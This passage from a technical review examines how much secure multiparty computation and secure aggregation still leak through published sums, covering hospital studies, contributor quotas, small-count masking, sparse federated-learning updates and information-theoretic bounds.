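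The researcher at LMU Munich used Rmind, a statistics program that separates private from public variables. The records were private, and the researcher could apply only certain functions to them, such as averages, quantiles and frequency tables, whose results became public. These controls restricted the kind of output but allowed small counts. The monthly tables the team used to calculate survival contain entries of 1 and 2. The researcher could also choose commands one at a time, and requested tables for subgroups. For routine use, Ballhausen and colleagues suggest a stricter arrangement in which the parties agree on a program beforehand and the servers run only that program.

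The results did not stay with the third party, because the principal investigator had to pass them on to the cooperation partners, and the team then published them. The paper gives the sex of the patients for Munich, 16 men and 8 women, and for both hospitals together, 29 men and 19 women. Subtracting Munich's counts from the totals shows that Rome had 13 men and 11 women. These are hospital totals and reveal nothing about any individual patient. If the paper had left out Munich's counts, outsiders could not have done this subtraction, but the Munich hospital still could have, because it knows its own patients. Rome could have worked out Munich's counts in the same way.

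The protocol worked as intended, and the agreements between the institutions would even have allowed them to share pseudonymised records. But the hospitals can do the same with every published count and, apart from rounding, every mean. For these figures, they learn as much about each other as if they had openly exchanged their subtotals.

The secure computation still kept the other hospital and the researcher from seeing a hospital's individual records, which link each patient's 44 items. Some of the results were also not sums, such as the median age of 66 over both hospitals. Neither hospital can find the other's median by subtracting its own.

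### Three computing parties, two data holders

The study used three servers to compute on data from only two hospitals. The three servers protected the records during the computation, but the third contributed no patient data, so it added nothing to the sums that could hide one hospital's figures from the other. Adding more servers would not have changed this without data from a third hospital.

| | Computing parties | Data holders | What a data holder can work out from a sum |
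|---|---|---|---|
| Munich–Rome study | 3 | 2 | The other hospital's total |
| Hospitals A, B and C | 3 | 3 | The combined total of the other two |
| HyFed with the fewest participants it allows | 2 | 3 | The combined total of the other two |

HyFed, the system with a separate server for the noise, has fewer computing parties than the Munich–Rome study but hides more in the result.

### Why the lawyers called the data pseudonymised

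A specialist law firm recommended treating the method as pseudonymisation rather than anonymisation. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, pseudonymised data are still personal data, because someone with additional information can link them to a person. Anonymous data fall outside the regulation. The hospitals therefore told patients in the consent form that they would process patient data in encrypted, pseudonymised form and share them with the study's partners, and they named the foreign partners.

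The legal experts also advised that patients must be asked for at least as much consent as in conventional data sharing. A law firm argued that the institutions were joint controllers, meaning they jointly decided why and how to process the data and shared responsibility for it. Ballhausen and colleagues recommend stating this explicitly in future agreements.

This was legal advice for one project, not a court ruling. It fits the technical facts, since the servers could rebuild the records by pooling their shares. But it concerns the processing of the records and does not settle whether a particular published table contains personal data.

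### Survival curves from 2 to 100 sites

The monthly tables in the Munich–Rome study served to estimate how long patients survived. Veeraragavan, Boudko and Nygård (2026), in *A multiparty homomorphic encryption approach to confidential federated Kaplan–Meier survival analysis*, tested what tables of this kind reveal when several sites add up their counts. A Kaplan–Meier curve shows the estimated proportion of patients who are still alive at each time t:

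S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … , with one factor for each time of death up to t

Here n₁ is the number of patients at risk just before the first time of death, meaning those who are alive and still under observation, and d₁ is the number who die at that time. If 4 of 40 patients die, the curve falls to 90%. If 6 others then leave the study and 3 of the remaining 30 die, it falls to 90% of 90%, or 81%.

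In the usual unencrypted procedure, the sites first agree on a common list of times. Each site sends the coordinator its counts of deaths and patients at risk at each time, and the coordinator sends back the totals. Veeraragavan and colleagues simulated this with synthetic breast cancer records and 2, 10, 30, 50, 70 or 100 sites. They distributed the records evenly in some runs and unevenly in others, with no, little or much duplication between sites. In each run, one site subtracted its own table from the totals and compared the result with the other sites' true combined table.

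The two tables matched in every entry, in all settings. Veeraragavan and colleagues acknowledge that this follows from the algebra, so the simulation could hardly have turned out differently. The perfect score at 100 sites means that one site recovered the combined counts of the other 99, not the counts of any one of them. The subtraction gives an individual site's table only when there are two sites.

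In the proposed remedy, the sites encrypt their counts with CKKS, a homomorphic scheme for approximate numbers, and the coordinator adds them up. Each site holds a share of the key, so all of them must take part in decrypting the totals. The system then calculates the curve and sends the sites only that, plus confidence bands if needed. In tests with 2 to 500 sites, the curve differed from the one for the pooled records by less than a hundred-millionth. The faster version took 0.39 seconds with two sites and 9.24 seconds with 500.

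Because the curve is practically the same with or without encryption, encryption does not change what the curve reveals. The subtraction fails because the sites never receive the table of totals. If the system encrypted the counts but then released the decrypted totals, each of two sites could still work out the other's table. The experiment compares an open procedure that releases the totals with an encrypted one that withholds them, so it changes two things at once. Their effects are easy to separate for two sites:

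| | Sites receive the totals | Sites receive only the curve |
|---|---|---|
| **Sites send open counts** | The coordinator sees each site's counts, and each site can work out the other's | The coordinator sees each site's counts, but the sites cannot simply subtract |
| **Sites send encrypted counts** | The coordinator cannot read the individual counts, but each site can work out the other's | The coordinator cannot read the individual counts, and the sites cannot simply subtract |

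Here too, withholding the totals depends on someone keeping them secret. Whoever combines the decryption shares sees the table, and Veeraragavan and colleagues allow either the coordinator or the group of decrypting parties to combine them. In their implementation, the decrypting parties are the sites. With two sites, the table would therefore be visible either to the coordinator, who must not share it, or to a site, which could subtract its own counts to find the other's. The security analysis assumes that the coordinator and the sites do not collude.

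Each site openly sends the coordinator every time at which one of its patients died or left observation. The coordinator merges the lists and sends the result to all sites. Veeraragavan and colleagues treat these times as non-sensitive. With two sites, any time in the merged list that is missing from one site's own list must have come from the other.

The curve also reveals the proportion of patients at risk who died at each time, d/n, because this determines the size of each drop. It does not reveal the two counts separately, since a drop of 10% could mean 3 deaths among 30 patients or 4 among 40. Veeraragavan and colleagues prove this for a reader without additional information, such as the number of patients at the start. A participating site has its own table and usually knows the size of the study. The simulations did not test how much it could infer from these and the curve. Researchers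 also often print the numbers at risk below a survival curve. In a study with two sites, each could subtract its own numbers from those to get the other's.

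## Zero entries and sums with a single contributor

Hospitals A and B could read each other's numbers because theirs were the only two in the sum. A larger group helps only if the other members have nonzero numbers to add. Suppose twenty hospitals securely count the patients who suffered a rare complication after an operation, and the total is 0. Counts can't be negative, so all twenty hospitals entered 0, and anyone who sees the total knows every input.

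Suppose instead that one hospital had three such patients and the other nineteen had none. That hospital is the only contributor, meaning the only participant whose value is not zero, so the total of 3 is exactly the value it entered. The nineteen zeros may hide which hospital had the patients, but they do not hide how many it had.

### Who knows that there was only one

An outsider cannot tell from a total of 3 alone how many hospitals contributed. There are 1,540 ways to distribute three patients among twenty hospitals, and one hospital has all three in only 20 of them. Without other information, the outsider therefore has little reason to suspect a single contributor. But a total of 1 can only come from one hospital with one patient.

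The contributor subtracts its own 3 from the total and learns that the other nineteen hospitals had no such patients. Outsiders may also know who contributed, for example if only one specialist clinic performs the operation on high-risk patients.

MISP's *SACTI* (2022) describes this problem among organisations that use MISP, an open-source platform, to share reports of cyber attacks. The organisations want to know how often an attack has occurred or how much damage it has done, but many hesitate to disclose their own figures. In prominent ransomware cases, everyone often knows there was only one victim, so the total damage is that victim's damage, however many others took part in the sum.

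A zero can be sensitive too. MISP warns that reports of observed threats may show hackers which attacks an organisation does not detect. If a group reports zero sightings of an attack that is under way, the attacker learns that no member of the group has noticed it.

### Values that can be negative

Unlike counts, values that can be negative can cancel each other out. Suppose the twenty hospitals add up the change in their patient numbers since last year. A total of 0 may mean that nothing changed anywhere, or that one hospital gained four patients and another lost four. A total of 1 no longer proves a single contributor, since +5 and −4 also add up to 1. The total also no longer limits the value at any single hospital, whereas a total count of 3 means that no hospital has more than 3 patients.

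Cancellation between positive and negative values can protect a hospital only if another hospital might also have contributed. If everyone knows that the other nineteen had no change, the total reveals the remaining hospital's value, whether positive or negative.

### Releasing a sum only if enough participants contribute

A sum can have a single contributor even when the protocol requires a minimum number of participants. In the pairwise-masking protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues, the coordinator obtains a sum only if enough participants finish, but those who send a zero also count towards the minimum. MISP therefore proposes a quota for contributors, under which the coordinator may publish a sum only if enough participants have entered something other than zero. The Dutch research organisation TNO developed a protocol for this, described in *Secure aggregation of sufficiently many private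 inputs* (Veugen, Spini and Muller, 2025).

In their main example, organisations report how often they have seen an "indicator of compromise", a technical trace that an attack leaves. Those that have not seen it enter 0. Every organisation must take part, because having seen an attack could itself be sensitive information. All messages travel through the coordinator, which cannot read those that participants encrypt for each other.

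In the simplest version, each participant would enter its value and an indicator that is 1 if the value is above zero and 0 otherwise. The participants would first securely add up the indicators, then add up the values only if the number of contributors reached the quota.

This works if everybody is semi-honest. But a participant with a value of 0 could set its indicator to 1. If the quota is three and there are two real contributors, this false indicator releases the sum of their values. The sum would still be correct, so nobody would notice. Veugen and colleagues therefore have the participants compute each indicator from the value, without revealing the indicator or the value.

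To do this, each participant writes its value in binary digits, or bits, and splits every bit into shares with Shamir's threshold scheme. A value is zero only if all its bits are zero. For a value with seven bits, x₀ to x₆, this gives

indicator = 1 − (1 − x₀)(1 − x₁) … (1 − x₆)

If any bit is 1, one of the brackets is 0, so the whole product is 0 and the indicator is 1.

The difficulty lies in multiplying numbers that nobody may see. Participants can add shared numbers without exchanging any messages, and they can cheaply reveal a sum of products if each product has only two factors. A product of seven would take extra communication. Veugen and colleagues avoid it by counting ones. A seven-bit value contains at most seven ones, so three bits are enough to write down their number, y. Those three bits in turn contain at most three ones, and two bits, z₀ and z₁, are enough for that number.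 If the value is zero, so are both counts, and if it is not, neither is either count. The formula therefore shrinks to

indicator = 1 − (1 − z₀)(1 − z₁)

An organisation with 100 sightings has the binary value 1100100, which contains three ones. Three is 011 in binary, which contains two ones, and two is 10. One of the two brackets is therefore 0, and the indicator is 1. Seven bits allow values up to 127, and one more round of counting would extend the limit to 2^127 − 1.

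### Checking zeros without seeing them

Each participant supplies the bits of its value and of both counts, so it could still make a zero look like a contribution by entering false counts. The others use only the shares to check whether each count matches the number of ones it is supposed to represent, and whether every supposed bit b satisfies b(1 − b) = 0, which is true only of 0 and 1.

Running each test separately would require many messages. The participants instead multiply the results by random weights and add them up, so that one combined test covers all the counts and another covers all the bits. Both must equal zero. The participants reveal the weights only after everyone has submitted their shares, which prevents a cheat from choosing errors that cancel out. The chance that a cheat passes by luck is 1 in p, where p is the large prime used as the modulus.

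If a test fails, the protocol stops. Otherwise the participants reveal the number of contributors, and they reveal the sum of the values only if that number reaches the quota. Below the quota, a coordinator cannot compute the sum, because honest participants don't send the shares it would need.

### From three participants to a hundred

Veugen and colleagues simulated the coordinator and all participants on one computer with a six-core processor. With three participants, the program computed about 200 sums per second. With twenty, it took 350 seconds to compute 1,000 sums, or about 3 per second. EasySMPC, which Wirth and colleagues built without a quota, computed at least 33 per second with the same number of participants. The tests were set up differently, so this comparison gives only a rough idea of how much the quota slows the computation.

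The protocol is meant for communities of about 100 organisations that typically report 10,000 indicators of compromise a day. Veugen and colleagues extrapolate from smaller groups that this would take 40,000 seconds, or about 11 hours, so the computation could run overnight. This estimate looks optimistic, because they found that the running time grew faster than the square of the number of participants. Even with quadratic growth, the 350 seconds would become 8,750 with a hundred participants, and 10,000 sums would take about a day.

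They attribute the steep growth to the test computer, which did the work of all participants. In practice each organisation would use its own machine, but messages would take time to travel between machines, a delay the simulation did not include. MISP describes the 2022 software as a research demonstrator unsuitable for operational use.

### What the quota does not prevent

The participants learn the number of contributors before they know whether they may compute the sum, so they learn it even if it falls short of the quota. If it is 0, everyone knows that every input was 0. The number of contributors can also make a published total more revealing. For example, if three participants contributed and the total is 3, each of them must have entered 1.

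The protocol also requires an honest majority. With twenty participants, any ten can recover a shared number, so ten colluders could read everyone else's value, whether or not the sum met the quota. With additive secret sharing, the same ten would learn only the combined total of the other ten. The protection is weaker because the protocol multiplies shared numbers. Recovering a product of two shared numbers takes nineteen shares, while recovering a single number takes ten, so with a higher threshold, recovering a product would take more shares than there are participants. Veugen and colleagues exclude the case in which a malicious coordinator admits enough accomplices to form a majority.

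A smaller gap is that a dishonest minority could hide a failed test by sending false shares when the participants reveal the test results. The others could detect this by comparing all the shares, but the implemented version does not do so. Veugen and colleagues expect this comparison to add little overhead.

No cryptographic check can establish whether a reported sighting happened. An organisation that has seen nothing can enter 1, and the protocol will treat it as a contributor. The false entry counts towards the quota, and the organisation that made it can subtract it from the published total. Veugen and colleagues therefore understate the risk when they argue that a false entry makes the result wrong but does not reveal anyone's data. The checks do ensure that nobody can fake a contribution without distorting the result.

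PRIDA, an alternative that Bozdemir, Özdemir and Önen published in 2024, uses two coordinators who check the quota together. Participants have to trust the two not to collude, which Veugen and colleagues consider its main weakness.

### FedProt's filter for single measurements

Participants can also remove risky entries before adding anything up, which requires no new cryptography. Burankova, Abele and colleagues (2025) take this approach in *Privacy-preserving multicenter differential protein abundance analysis with FedProt*. FedProt is a program for finding proteins whose amounts differ between two groups, such as patients and healthy people. Three or more institutions take part, each with its own set of samples, called a cohort. The measuring instruments miss many proteins in some samples, so the data have gaps. Where the instruments cannot tell similar proteins apart, the data list them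 together as a protein group.

FedProt needs only sums over all samples to fit its statistical model, and the institutions compute these sums with additive secret sharing. If a cohort has just one measurement of a protein group, the cohort's contribution to such a sum describes a single person. FedProt therefore deletes the measurement and treats it as missing. It does the same if only one sample in a comparison group has a value, for example if a cohort has a value for only one patient.

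This rule counts samples within a cohort, whereas the quota of Veugen and colleagues counts participants, so the two can lead to opposite decisions. If hospital A measured a protein in one patient, and B and C measured it in fifteen each, a sum over all 31 patients would hide A's patient fairly well. FedProt still deletes the value, because A applies the rule without regard to the other cohorts. If A measured the protein in fifteen patients, and B and C did not detect it, the rule deletes nothing, although A is the only contributor and the sum is A's own subtotal. Another filter, which removes protein groups with too many missing values overall, may catch this case, but the coordinator can change its threshold.

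The coordinator would also know which institution the subtotal came from. Each institution sends the coordinator a list of the protein groups it has detected, without secret sharing, because the list contains names rather than numbers. An earlier version of the work, *Privacy-Preserving Multi-center Differential Protein Abundance Analysis with FedProt* (Burankova, Abele and colleagues, 2024), also describes a step in which the coordinator counts how many cohorts lack data on each protein group. FedProt uses this count to set up the model correctly, but not to enforce a quota.

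The filter discards data, and the published accuracy figures do not include this loss. In tests with human blood serum from three centres and bacteria from five laboratories, FedProt's results differed from those of a pooled analysis by at most 4 × 10⁻¹², and it identified exactly the same proteins. But Burankova and colleagues compared only the protein groups that all the methods in the test could process, and for the bacteria they also switched off the rule about single values in a comparison group. The tests show that secret sharing does not distort the results, but they do not show how many findings a consortium would lose to the filter.

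### Masking counts below five

The hospitals in the German rare-disease studies masked counts from 1 to 4 as "<5". According to Zoch and colleagues, the hospitals did not need patient consent because they masked these counts and only anonymous results left each site.

The rule leaves zeros visible, so the data management centre could see which hospitals had no cases. If one hospital had twelve cases and the others none, the tables would show both the number and the hospital.

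Japan's national database of health insurance claims has a stricter rule. According to *Nationwide comprehensive epidemiological study of rare diseases in Japan*, researchers may not disclose any count from 0 to 9 for a disease in a particular year, sex and age group. A hidden entry therefore doesn't show whether there were any patients. Researchers can get round the restriction by merging groups. For example, if 6 male and 7 female patients aged 10 to 14 had a disease, researchers may publish the total of 13, but readers can't tell how many were male or female.

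*Balancing Accuracy and Privacy in Federated Queries of Clinical Data Repositories* (Yu and Weber, 2020) measures how much accuracy is lost when hospitals mask small counts. It simulates a network of 100 hospitals in which each hospital reports any count from 1 to 9 as 10. Two large American research networks mask small counts in much the same way. If the only patient who matches a search has been to one hospital, the simulated network reports 10 patients, an error of 900%. If that patient has been to all 100 hospitals, it reports 1,000.

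Masking hardly matters for common conditions. In searches that matched 10,000 patients, it raised the upper estimate from 19,470 to 19,477. Both figures are almost twice the true number because the network counted patients at each hospital they had visited, which was two on average. Masking therefore matters most in research on rare diseases, where, as Zoch and colleagues point out, even a few cases can make a big difference.

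### Adding first and masking afterwards

The secure sums that Zoch and colleagues suggest would make masking at each hospital unnecessary. Wettstein, Kussel and colleagues (2022), in *Secure Multi-Party Computation Based Distributed Feasibility Queries*, developed such a system to let German university hospitals find out whether they have enough patients between them for a planned study. In rare diseases, a hospital's location can help identify its few patients. A total for the whole consortium does not reveal that location, and no outside party has to handle the small counts.

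Yu and Weber also tested a secure sum. It protected small counts at individual hospitals as well as masking did, introduced no masking error and took about a tenth of a second longer. It still counted patients twice if they had been to two hospitals. A more serious drawback is that it needs every hospital to respond. Yu and Weber expect some hospitals in any large network not to, so they consider the method practical only for small networks. Wettstein and colleagues' system also gives no result if even one hospital doesn't send its share. With masking, a network can still add up the counts from the hospitals that respond.

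The case for secure sums concerns the individual counts. The total may still need protection, as Wettstein and colleagues acknowledge. Four examples with five hospitals show how the rules differ:

| Counts at the five hospitals | Each hospital masks 1 to 4 | Secure sum without a quota | Secure sum with a quota of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 4, 1, 2 | "<5" five times, so the total is between 5 and 20 | 12 | 5 contributors, total 12 |
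| 12, 0, 0, 0, 0 | All five counts are visible | 12 | 1 contributor, no total |
| 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | "<5" three times and two zeros, so the total is between 3 and 12 | 3 | 3 contributors, total 3 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | All five counts are visible | 0 | 0 contributors, no total |

In the first example, the secure sum is clearly better than masking because it gives the exact total and hides every hospital's count. In the second, it hides which hospital had the twelve patients, but anyone who knows that only one hospital treats the disease can still learn that hospital's count from the total unless the quota is applied.

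The third example meets the quota, but the published total describes only three people. The hospitals could protect them too by refusing to publish any total below five. They would still need the quota, because the second example's total of twelve would pass this minimum even though all twelve patients come from one hospital.

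## Sparse vectors and the positions they expose

A model update or a table of gene variants is a vector, a list of numbers in a fixed order. Secure aggregation adds vectors position by position, so a sum of vectors with a million entries is a million separate sums, each with its own contributors. If fifty hospitals take part and only one has patients with a rare variant, the total at that position is that hospital's count. To prevent this, a quota would have to apply to each position separately.

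Such positions can be common. Suppose each of the fifty hospitals has a 2% chance of having a patient with a given variant, independently of the others. Then 36% of these variants appear at no hospital and 37% at exactly one, so 58% of the nonzero totals are a single hospital's count.

Real data can be sparser still. In *Secure Sparse Matrix Multiplications and their Applications to Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, Damie, Peter and colleagues (2025) compare public datasets and find that larger ones tend to have a higher share of zeros. A film dataset with 1,700 columns is 95% zeros, and one from the photo site Flickr with 500,000 columns is 99.999% zeros, which leaves about five non-zero entries per row. The share of zeros rises because people don't watch proportionally more films when a catalogue grows.

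### A rare word and the person who typed it

In the keyboard example of Bonawitz and colleagues, the summed update shows that one or more users typed a word, but not which users. This protects them well if the word is "tomorrow". But suppose the word is the name of a small village, and the coordinator knows that only one phone in the round belongs to someone who lives there. A non-zero entry for the village then suggests that this person typed its name. If nobody else did, the summed entries for the word come from this person alone, so the coordinator can read that part of their update.

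Bonawitz and colleagues point out that when all users but one enter zero, secure aggregation works like a "dining cryptographers network", a protocol for publishing a message without revealing who sent it. Everyone can read the message, so the sender stays anonymous only if its content doesn't identify them.

### Values and patterns

Sparse vectors can leak in two ways. The sum reveals the value at any position that only one participant uses. This is output leakage, so encrypting the messages cannot prevent it. The messages may also reveal which positions each participant uses, even if all the values stay hidden. A protocol can prevent this, but many do not, because hiding the positions adds a lot of overhead.

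The positions of the non-zero values can be as sensitive as the values themselves. They may show which words a phone's owner has typed or which diseases a hospital treats. In a table with one row per patient and a 1 for every diagnosis, all the non-zero values are the same, so the positions contain all the information.

Participants can also make a vector sparse on purpose, sending only a small part of a model update to save traffic. They usually send the entries with the largest absolute values, a method called top-K selection. *OLIVE* (Kato, Cao and Yoshikawa, 2022) tested how much the positions of these entries reveal. In its setting, a secure hardware enclave adds up the updates, but the server's operator can watch which memory addresses the enclave uses and so learn the positions of each participant's entries.

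In one test, participants trained an image classifier with 100 categories, and each had pictures from only two of them. They sent the top 1.25% of their entries. From the positions alone, an observer could identify a participant's categories with an accuracy of about 90% or better. When participants sent only 0.3%, the observer almost always succeeded. Sending fewer entries reduces communication, but the positions then reveal more about the participants' data. The observer also needs some example data, though 100 images were enough for handwritten digits. Kato and colleagues warn that when a model is trained on medical data, the categories could be cancer diagnoses.

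### The cost of hiding the zeros

Ordinary pairwise masking hides which entries are nonzero because participants mask every entry, and a masked zero looks like any other random number. But each phone must then send the whole vector, even if most of it is zeros. With about a million 16-bit entries and 1,024 users, the protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues requires about 3.6 megabytes per phone. Sending just 1% of the entries with their positions, without any protection, would take about 47 kilobytes.

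Leaving out entries doesn't work with pairwise masks, because a mask cancels only if both members of the pair send the same position. Ergün, Sami and Güler (2021), in *Sparsified Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*, measured how often users' positions overlap when 30 users each send the largest tenth of their entries. When the users had similar data, any two of them shared about 30% of their positions at the start of training. Later they shared about 10%, no more than if they had chosen positions at random. The coordinator would have to reconstruct the masks that didn't cancel, and could then read the individual values.

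A method that sends only selected entries must therefore reveal their positions, choose them at random so that they leak nothing about the data, or hide them cryptographically.

### Random positions that the coordinator can see

In SparseSecAgg, the protocol of Ergün and colleagues, each pair of users agrees on a small random set of positions that both will send. A user sends every position it has agreed on with at least one partner, so each mask has a counterpart. Users openly tell the coordinator which positions they are sending. In a single round, this reveals nothing about their data, because they choose the positions independently of it.

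The privacy guarantee is a number of contributors per position:

T = (1 − e^(−α)) × (1 − θ) × (1 − γ) × N

N is the number of users, α is roughly the share of entries each of them sends, θ is the share of users who drop out, and γ is the share who collude. T is the number of honest users whose entries are summed at any one position. Colluders can learn the sum of these T entries but nothing more about them. With 100 users who each send a tenth of their entries, 30% of whom drop out and a third of whom collude, T is between 4 and 5. If everyone sent the full vector, T would be about 47.

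Ergün and colleagues prove this only in the limit as the number of users grows without bound. For ten hospitals that each send a tenth of their entries, T is about 1 even if nobody drops out or colludes. Under the protocol's selection rule, about 31% of positions would receive entries from exactly two hospitals, and those entries would be no better protected than in a two-hospital sum.

Even with 100 users, some entries remain exposed. In a test with a third of the users colluding and each user sending a fifth of the entries, 0.07% of the model's roughly 165,000 entries, or about 115, had only one honest contributor.

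When users sent a tenth of their entries, each user's traffic per round fell from 0.66 to 0.083 megabytes. Training took slightly more rounds, but reaching the same accuracy still required 7.8 times less total traffic for a set of small colour photographs and 17.9 times less for handwritten digits.

Random positions are by themselves unrelated to the data, so Kato and colleagues see no risk in revealing them. But the coordinator can also use them to see whose entries went into which sum. *Secure Gradient Aggregation with Sparsification for Resource-Limited Federated Learning* (Sami and Güler, 2024) shows that this can expose users' data over many rounds. In its experiment, five users with one image each sent 1% of their entries per round under secure aggregation, while the server kept the model unchanged. The server could not recover the images after one round, but after 500 it could reconstruct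 them closely, whether the users had chosen positions at random or by size. The users chose their positions independently rather than in pairs as in SparseSecAgg, but the coordinator sees the positions in both cases.

Sami and Güler also tried giving everyone in a group the same random positions, so that the positions no longer distinguished one member from another. But accuracy began to fall at about 20 users per group, and in smaller groups the sum itself revealed more about each user's images.

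### Hidden positions

TinySecAgg, the protocol that Sami and Güler propose instead, hides the random positions as well as the values. Before each round, users choose their positions and send one another encoded pieces of them. During the round, they send masked values, and the pieces ensure that each value is added at the right position without anyone learning where it went. The coordinator and a limited number of colluding users provably learn nothing about the honest users' values or positions beyond what the sum reveals.

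In tests with 100 users, TinySecAgg reduced traffic during training by a factor of up to 22.5. This figure leaves out the preparation, in which each user sends every other user two pieces for each chosen position. With a model of a million entries, 1% of positions chosen and the settings used in the tests, each user would send about 50 billion numbers per round, compared with a million for the bare update. Sami and Güler suggest preparing when the network is quiet, but on a phone with a metered connection the preparation would still cost far more than it saves.

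Even when the positions are hidden, the sum can expose individual users' values. If 100 users each choose 1% of positions at random, about 58% of the non-zero entries in the sum come from a single user. The coordinator can read these values exactly, but it doesn't know whose they are.

Tang, Zhu and Tang (2026), in *Secure Aggregation with Top-K Sparsification in Decentralized Federated Learning*, extend the approach to top-K selection in a network without a coordinator. Users disguise their positions with a secret random reordering. The paper's small example has five users who each send two of four entries. User 5 drops out, which leaves the following contributions:

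| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | | x | | x |
| User 2 | | | x | x |
| User 3 | x | | x | |
| User 4 | | x | x | |
| Contributors | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Every user who stays to the end learns the four sums but not this table. The first sum is user 3's exact value, because user 5, who would also have contributed at position 1, dropped out. Under Tang and colleagues' security definition, this isn't a leak, because the sum itself reveals the value.

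Limiting which patterns of non-zero entries are possible can reduce the overhead of hiding them. *PREAMBLE* (2025) describes a two-server system for vectors whose non-zero entries all fall in a few blocks. Participants split these vectors into compact shares, and the pattern stays hidden.

### Public counts

Other statistics require products of sparse tables. Suppose a table X has one row per patient and one column per diagnosis, with a 1 for each diagnosis the patient has. The product XᵀX gives the number of patients who have each pair of diagnoses. Every entry is again a sum over patients, and only one patient may contribute to the entry for two rare diseases.

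Damie and colleagues compute such products on secret-shared data. The data owners send shares of the values and positions of their non-zero entries to a group of servers, which sort the entries by position and combine those that belong together. The servers learn neither the values nor the positions, provided that they follow the protocol and don't collude beyond the limit of the sharing scheme. But they do learn how many non-zero entries each row has.

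Damie and colleagues argue that some disclosure of this kind is unavoidable. An algorithm saves work by skipping zeros, so its workload depends on how many there are. In their tests, multiplying a sparse table by its transpose took about 100 times less communication than the ordinary secure method when 99.9% of entries were zero, and 1,000 times less at 99.99%. Multiplying a table by a single vector generally took more communication than the ordinary method but needed far less memory. For one large table, the ordinary method would have needed 19 terabytes of memory.

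The counts are harmless if all rows have the same number of entries, as in one test dataset, a log of access requests that all had the same number of properties. In a patient table, the count is the number of diagnoses, which may itself be sensitive. Data owners could submit rows through an anonymising network, so that the servers see the counts but not whose they are. This works less well for unusual rows. In a dataset of book ratings, 90% of readers had rated fewer than ten books, but one had rated nearly 10,000, and anyone who knew of such a reader could recognise the row.

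Owners can also pad short rows with dummy entries. Padding every row to the length of the longest hides all differences in length, but for a film dataset it increased memory use almost a hundredfold. Sorting the rows into a few size classes and padding within each class only doubled memory use. The servers then learn each row's size class instead of its exact number of entries.

### Public positions

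The protocol in *Efficient Privacy-Preserving Sparse Matrix-Vector Multiplication Using Homomorphic Encryption* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) reveals more. A cloud server multiplies one client's sparse table by another client's vector under encryption. The first client openly tells the second which columns contain non-zero entries, so that the second can arrange its vector to match.

The paper describes the positions as known to all parties, but states in its security analysis that the cloud does not learn them. The cloud receives the dimensions of the encrypted blocks, which depend on how many entries the rows have. The values stay hidden as long as all three parties follow the protocol and do not collude.

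In return, the computation is much faster. On ten tables, it ran between 14 and about 5,900 times as fast as the fastest of three other encrypted methods, and used between 2.4 and 18 times less memory than the one that needed the least. The largest speed-up was on a table with 62,586 rows, as many columns and fewer than 150,000 non-zero entries, where the time fell from almost 21 hours to under 13 seconds.

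Gao and colleagues give road and power networks as suitable uses. Everyone can see which places a road connects, but the traffic on it may be confidential. They acknowledge that in patient records the pattern itself may be the main secret. With the table of diagnoses, the first client would reveal to the second almost everything the encryption is supposed to protect. Gao and colleagues leave federated use to future work.

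| | What becomes public besides the result | Reported saving | When the disclosure is harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ergün and colleagues | Each user's random positions, to the coordinator | 7.8 to 17.9 times less traffic | Many users, and few rounds with the same data |
| Sami and Güler | Nothing about individual positions | Up to 22.5 times less traffic during training, but far more before it | Not applicable |
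| Damie and colleagues | The number of non-zero entries in each row | 100 to 1,000 times less communication for products of two very sparse tables | Rows of equal length, or counts that are not sensitive |
| Gao and colleagues | The columns of the non-zero entries, to the other client | 14 to 5,900 times less computing time | A pattern that is already public |

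## How much a sum reveals as participants are added

When several participants contribute to an entry, the sum no longer equals any one participant's value, but it still reveals something about each of them. Two studies have measured how much, and their results seem to conflict. In 2022, Elkordy and colleagues found that the information a summed model update carries about one user shrinks quickly as more users join. In 2024, Ngo and colleagues found that a server could almost always tell which of two known updates a client had sent, even when the sum included 90 clients.

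### Bits learned from a single number

The mutual information between a hospital's value X and a sum S is the uncertainty about X that the sum removes:

I(X; S) = H(X) − H(X | S)

H(X), the entropy of X, is the uncertainty about X before anyone sees the sum S, measured in bits. A value with two equally likely possibilities has an entropy of 1 bit, and one with a hundred has log₂ 100, or about 6.64 bits. H(X | S) is the average uncertainty about X that remains after the sum is seen.

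Suppose two hospitals each have either no cases or one case of a disease, with equal probability. Half the time, the total is 0 or 2, and an outsider then knows both numbers. The other half of the time, it is 1, and the outsider knows no more about either hospital than before. On average, the total reveals half of the one bit of uncertainty about each hospital's number.

In *On the generic structures of the protocols for quantum auction*, Sandhu, Mishra and Pathak (2026) calculated the leakage for values equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 99. The middle column shows their results for someone who sees only the sum. A participant can also subtract its own value from the sum, so in a group of three it learns what an outsider would learn from a sum of two.

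| Participants | Bits an outsider learns about one value | Bits another participant learns |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.721 | 6.64 (everything) |
| 3 | 0.316 | 0.721 |
| 5 | 0.163 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.076 | 0.085 |
| 20 | 0.037 | 0.039 |
| 50 | 0.015 | 0.015 |

With five or more participants, the number of bits leaked to an outsider matches ½ log₂(N/(N−1)) to within 2%, where N is the number of participants. Doubling the group therefore roughly halves the leak. The range of possible values hardly changes the number of bits leaked, but those bits are a smaller share of the secret when the range is wider. In a group of five, the outsider learns about 2.5% of a number between 0 and 99, but about 17% of a yes-or-no answer.

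Baccarini and colleagues derived the same logarithmic formula for values that follow a bell curve. For realistic salaries, they found that five spectators keep the loss below 5% of the original entropy and that 24 are needed to reduce it to 1%. Including the target and one curious contributor, these groups have 7 and 26 members.

These percentages are less reliable than the figures in bits, because the entropy of a continuous quantity depends on its unit. If Baccarini and colleagues had expressed the salaries in a unit ten times smaller, the loss with the same five spectators would have been about 2%. Their tests with whole numbers from 0 to 15 showed that values near either end of the range are less protected than those in the middle. A sum therefore reveals more about the best-paid person in a small group than the average loss suggests.

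### From one number to a model update

A model update contains thousands or millions of numbers. For a single training round in which each user computes an update from one batch of examples, Elkordy and colleagues proved that

I ≤ C d* / ((N − 1) B) + (d*/2) ln(N/(N − 1))

Here, I is the information that the summed update carries about one user's update, beyond what the sums from earlier rounds revealed. N is the number of users, B is the number of examples in each user's batch, and C is a constant that depends on how the updates vary. The number of independent directions in which the updates vary is d*, which cannot exceed the number of parameters and may be much smaller. For example, two parameters that always change in proportion count as one direction.

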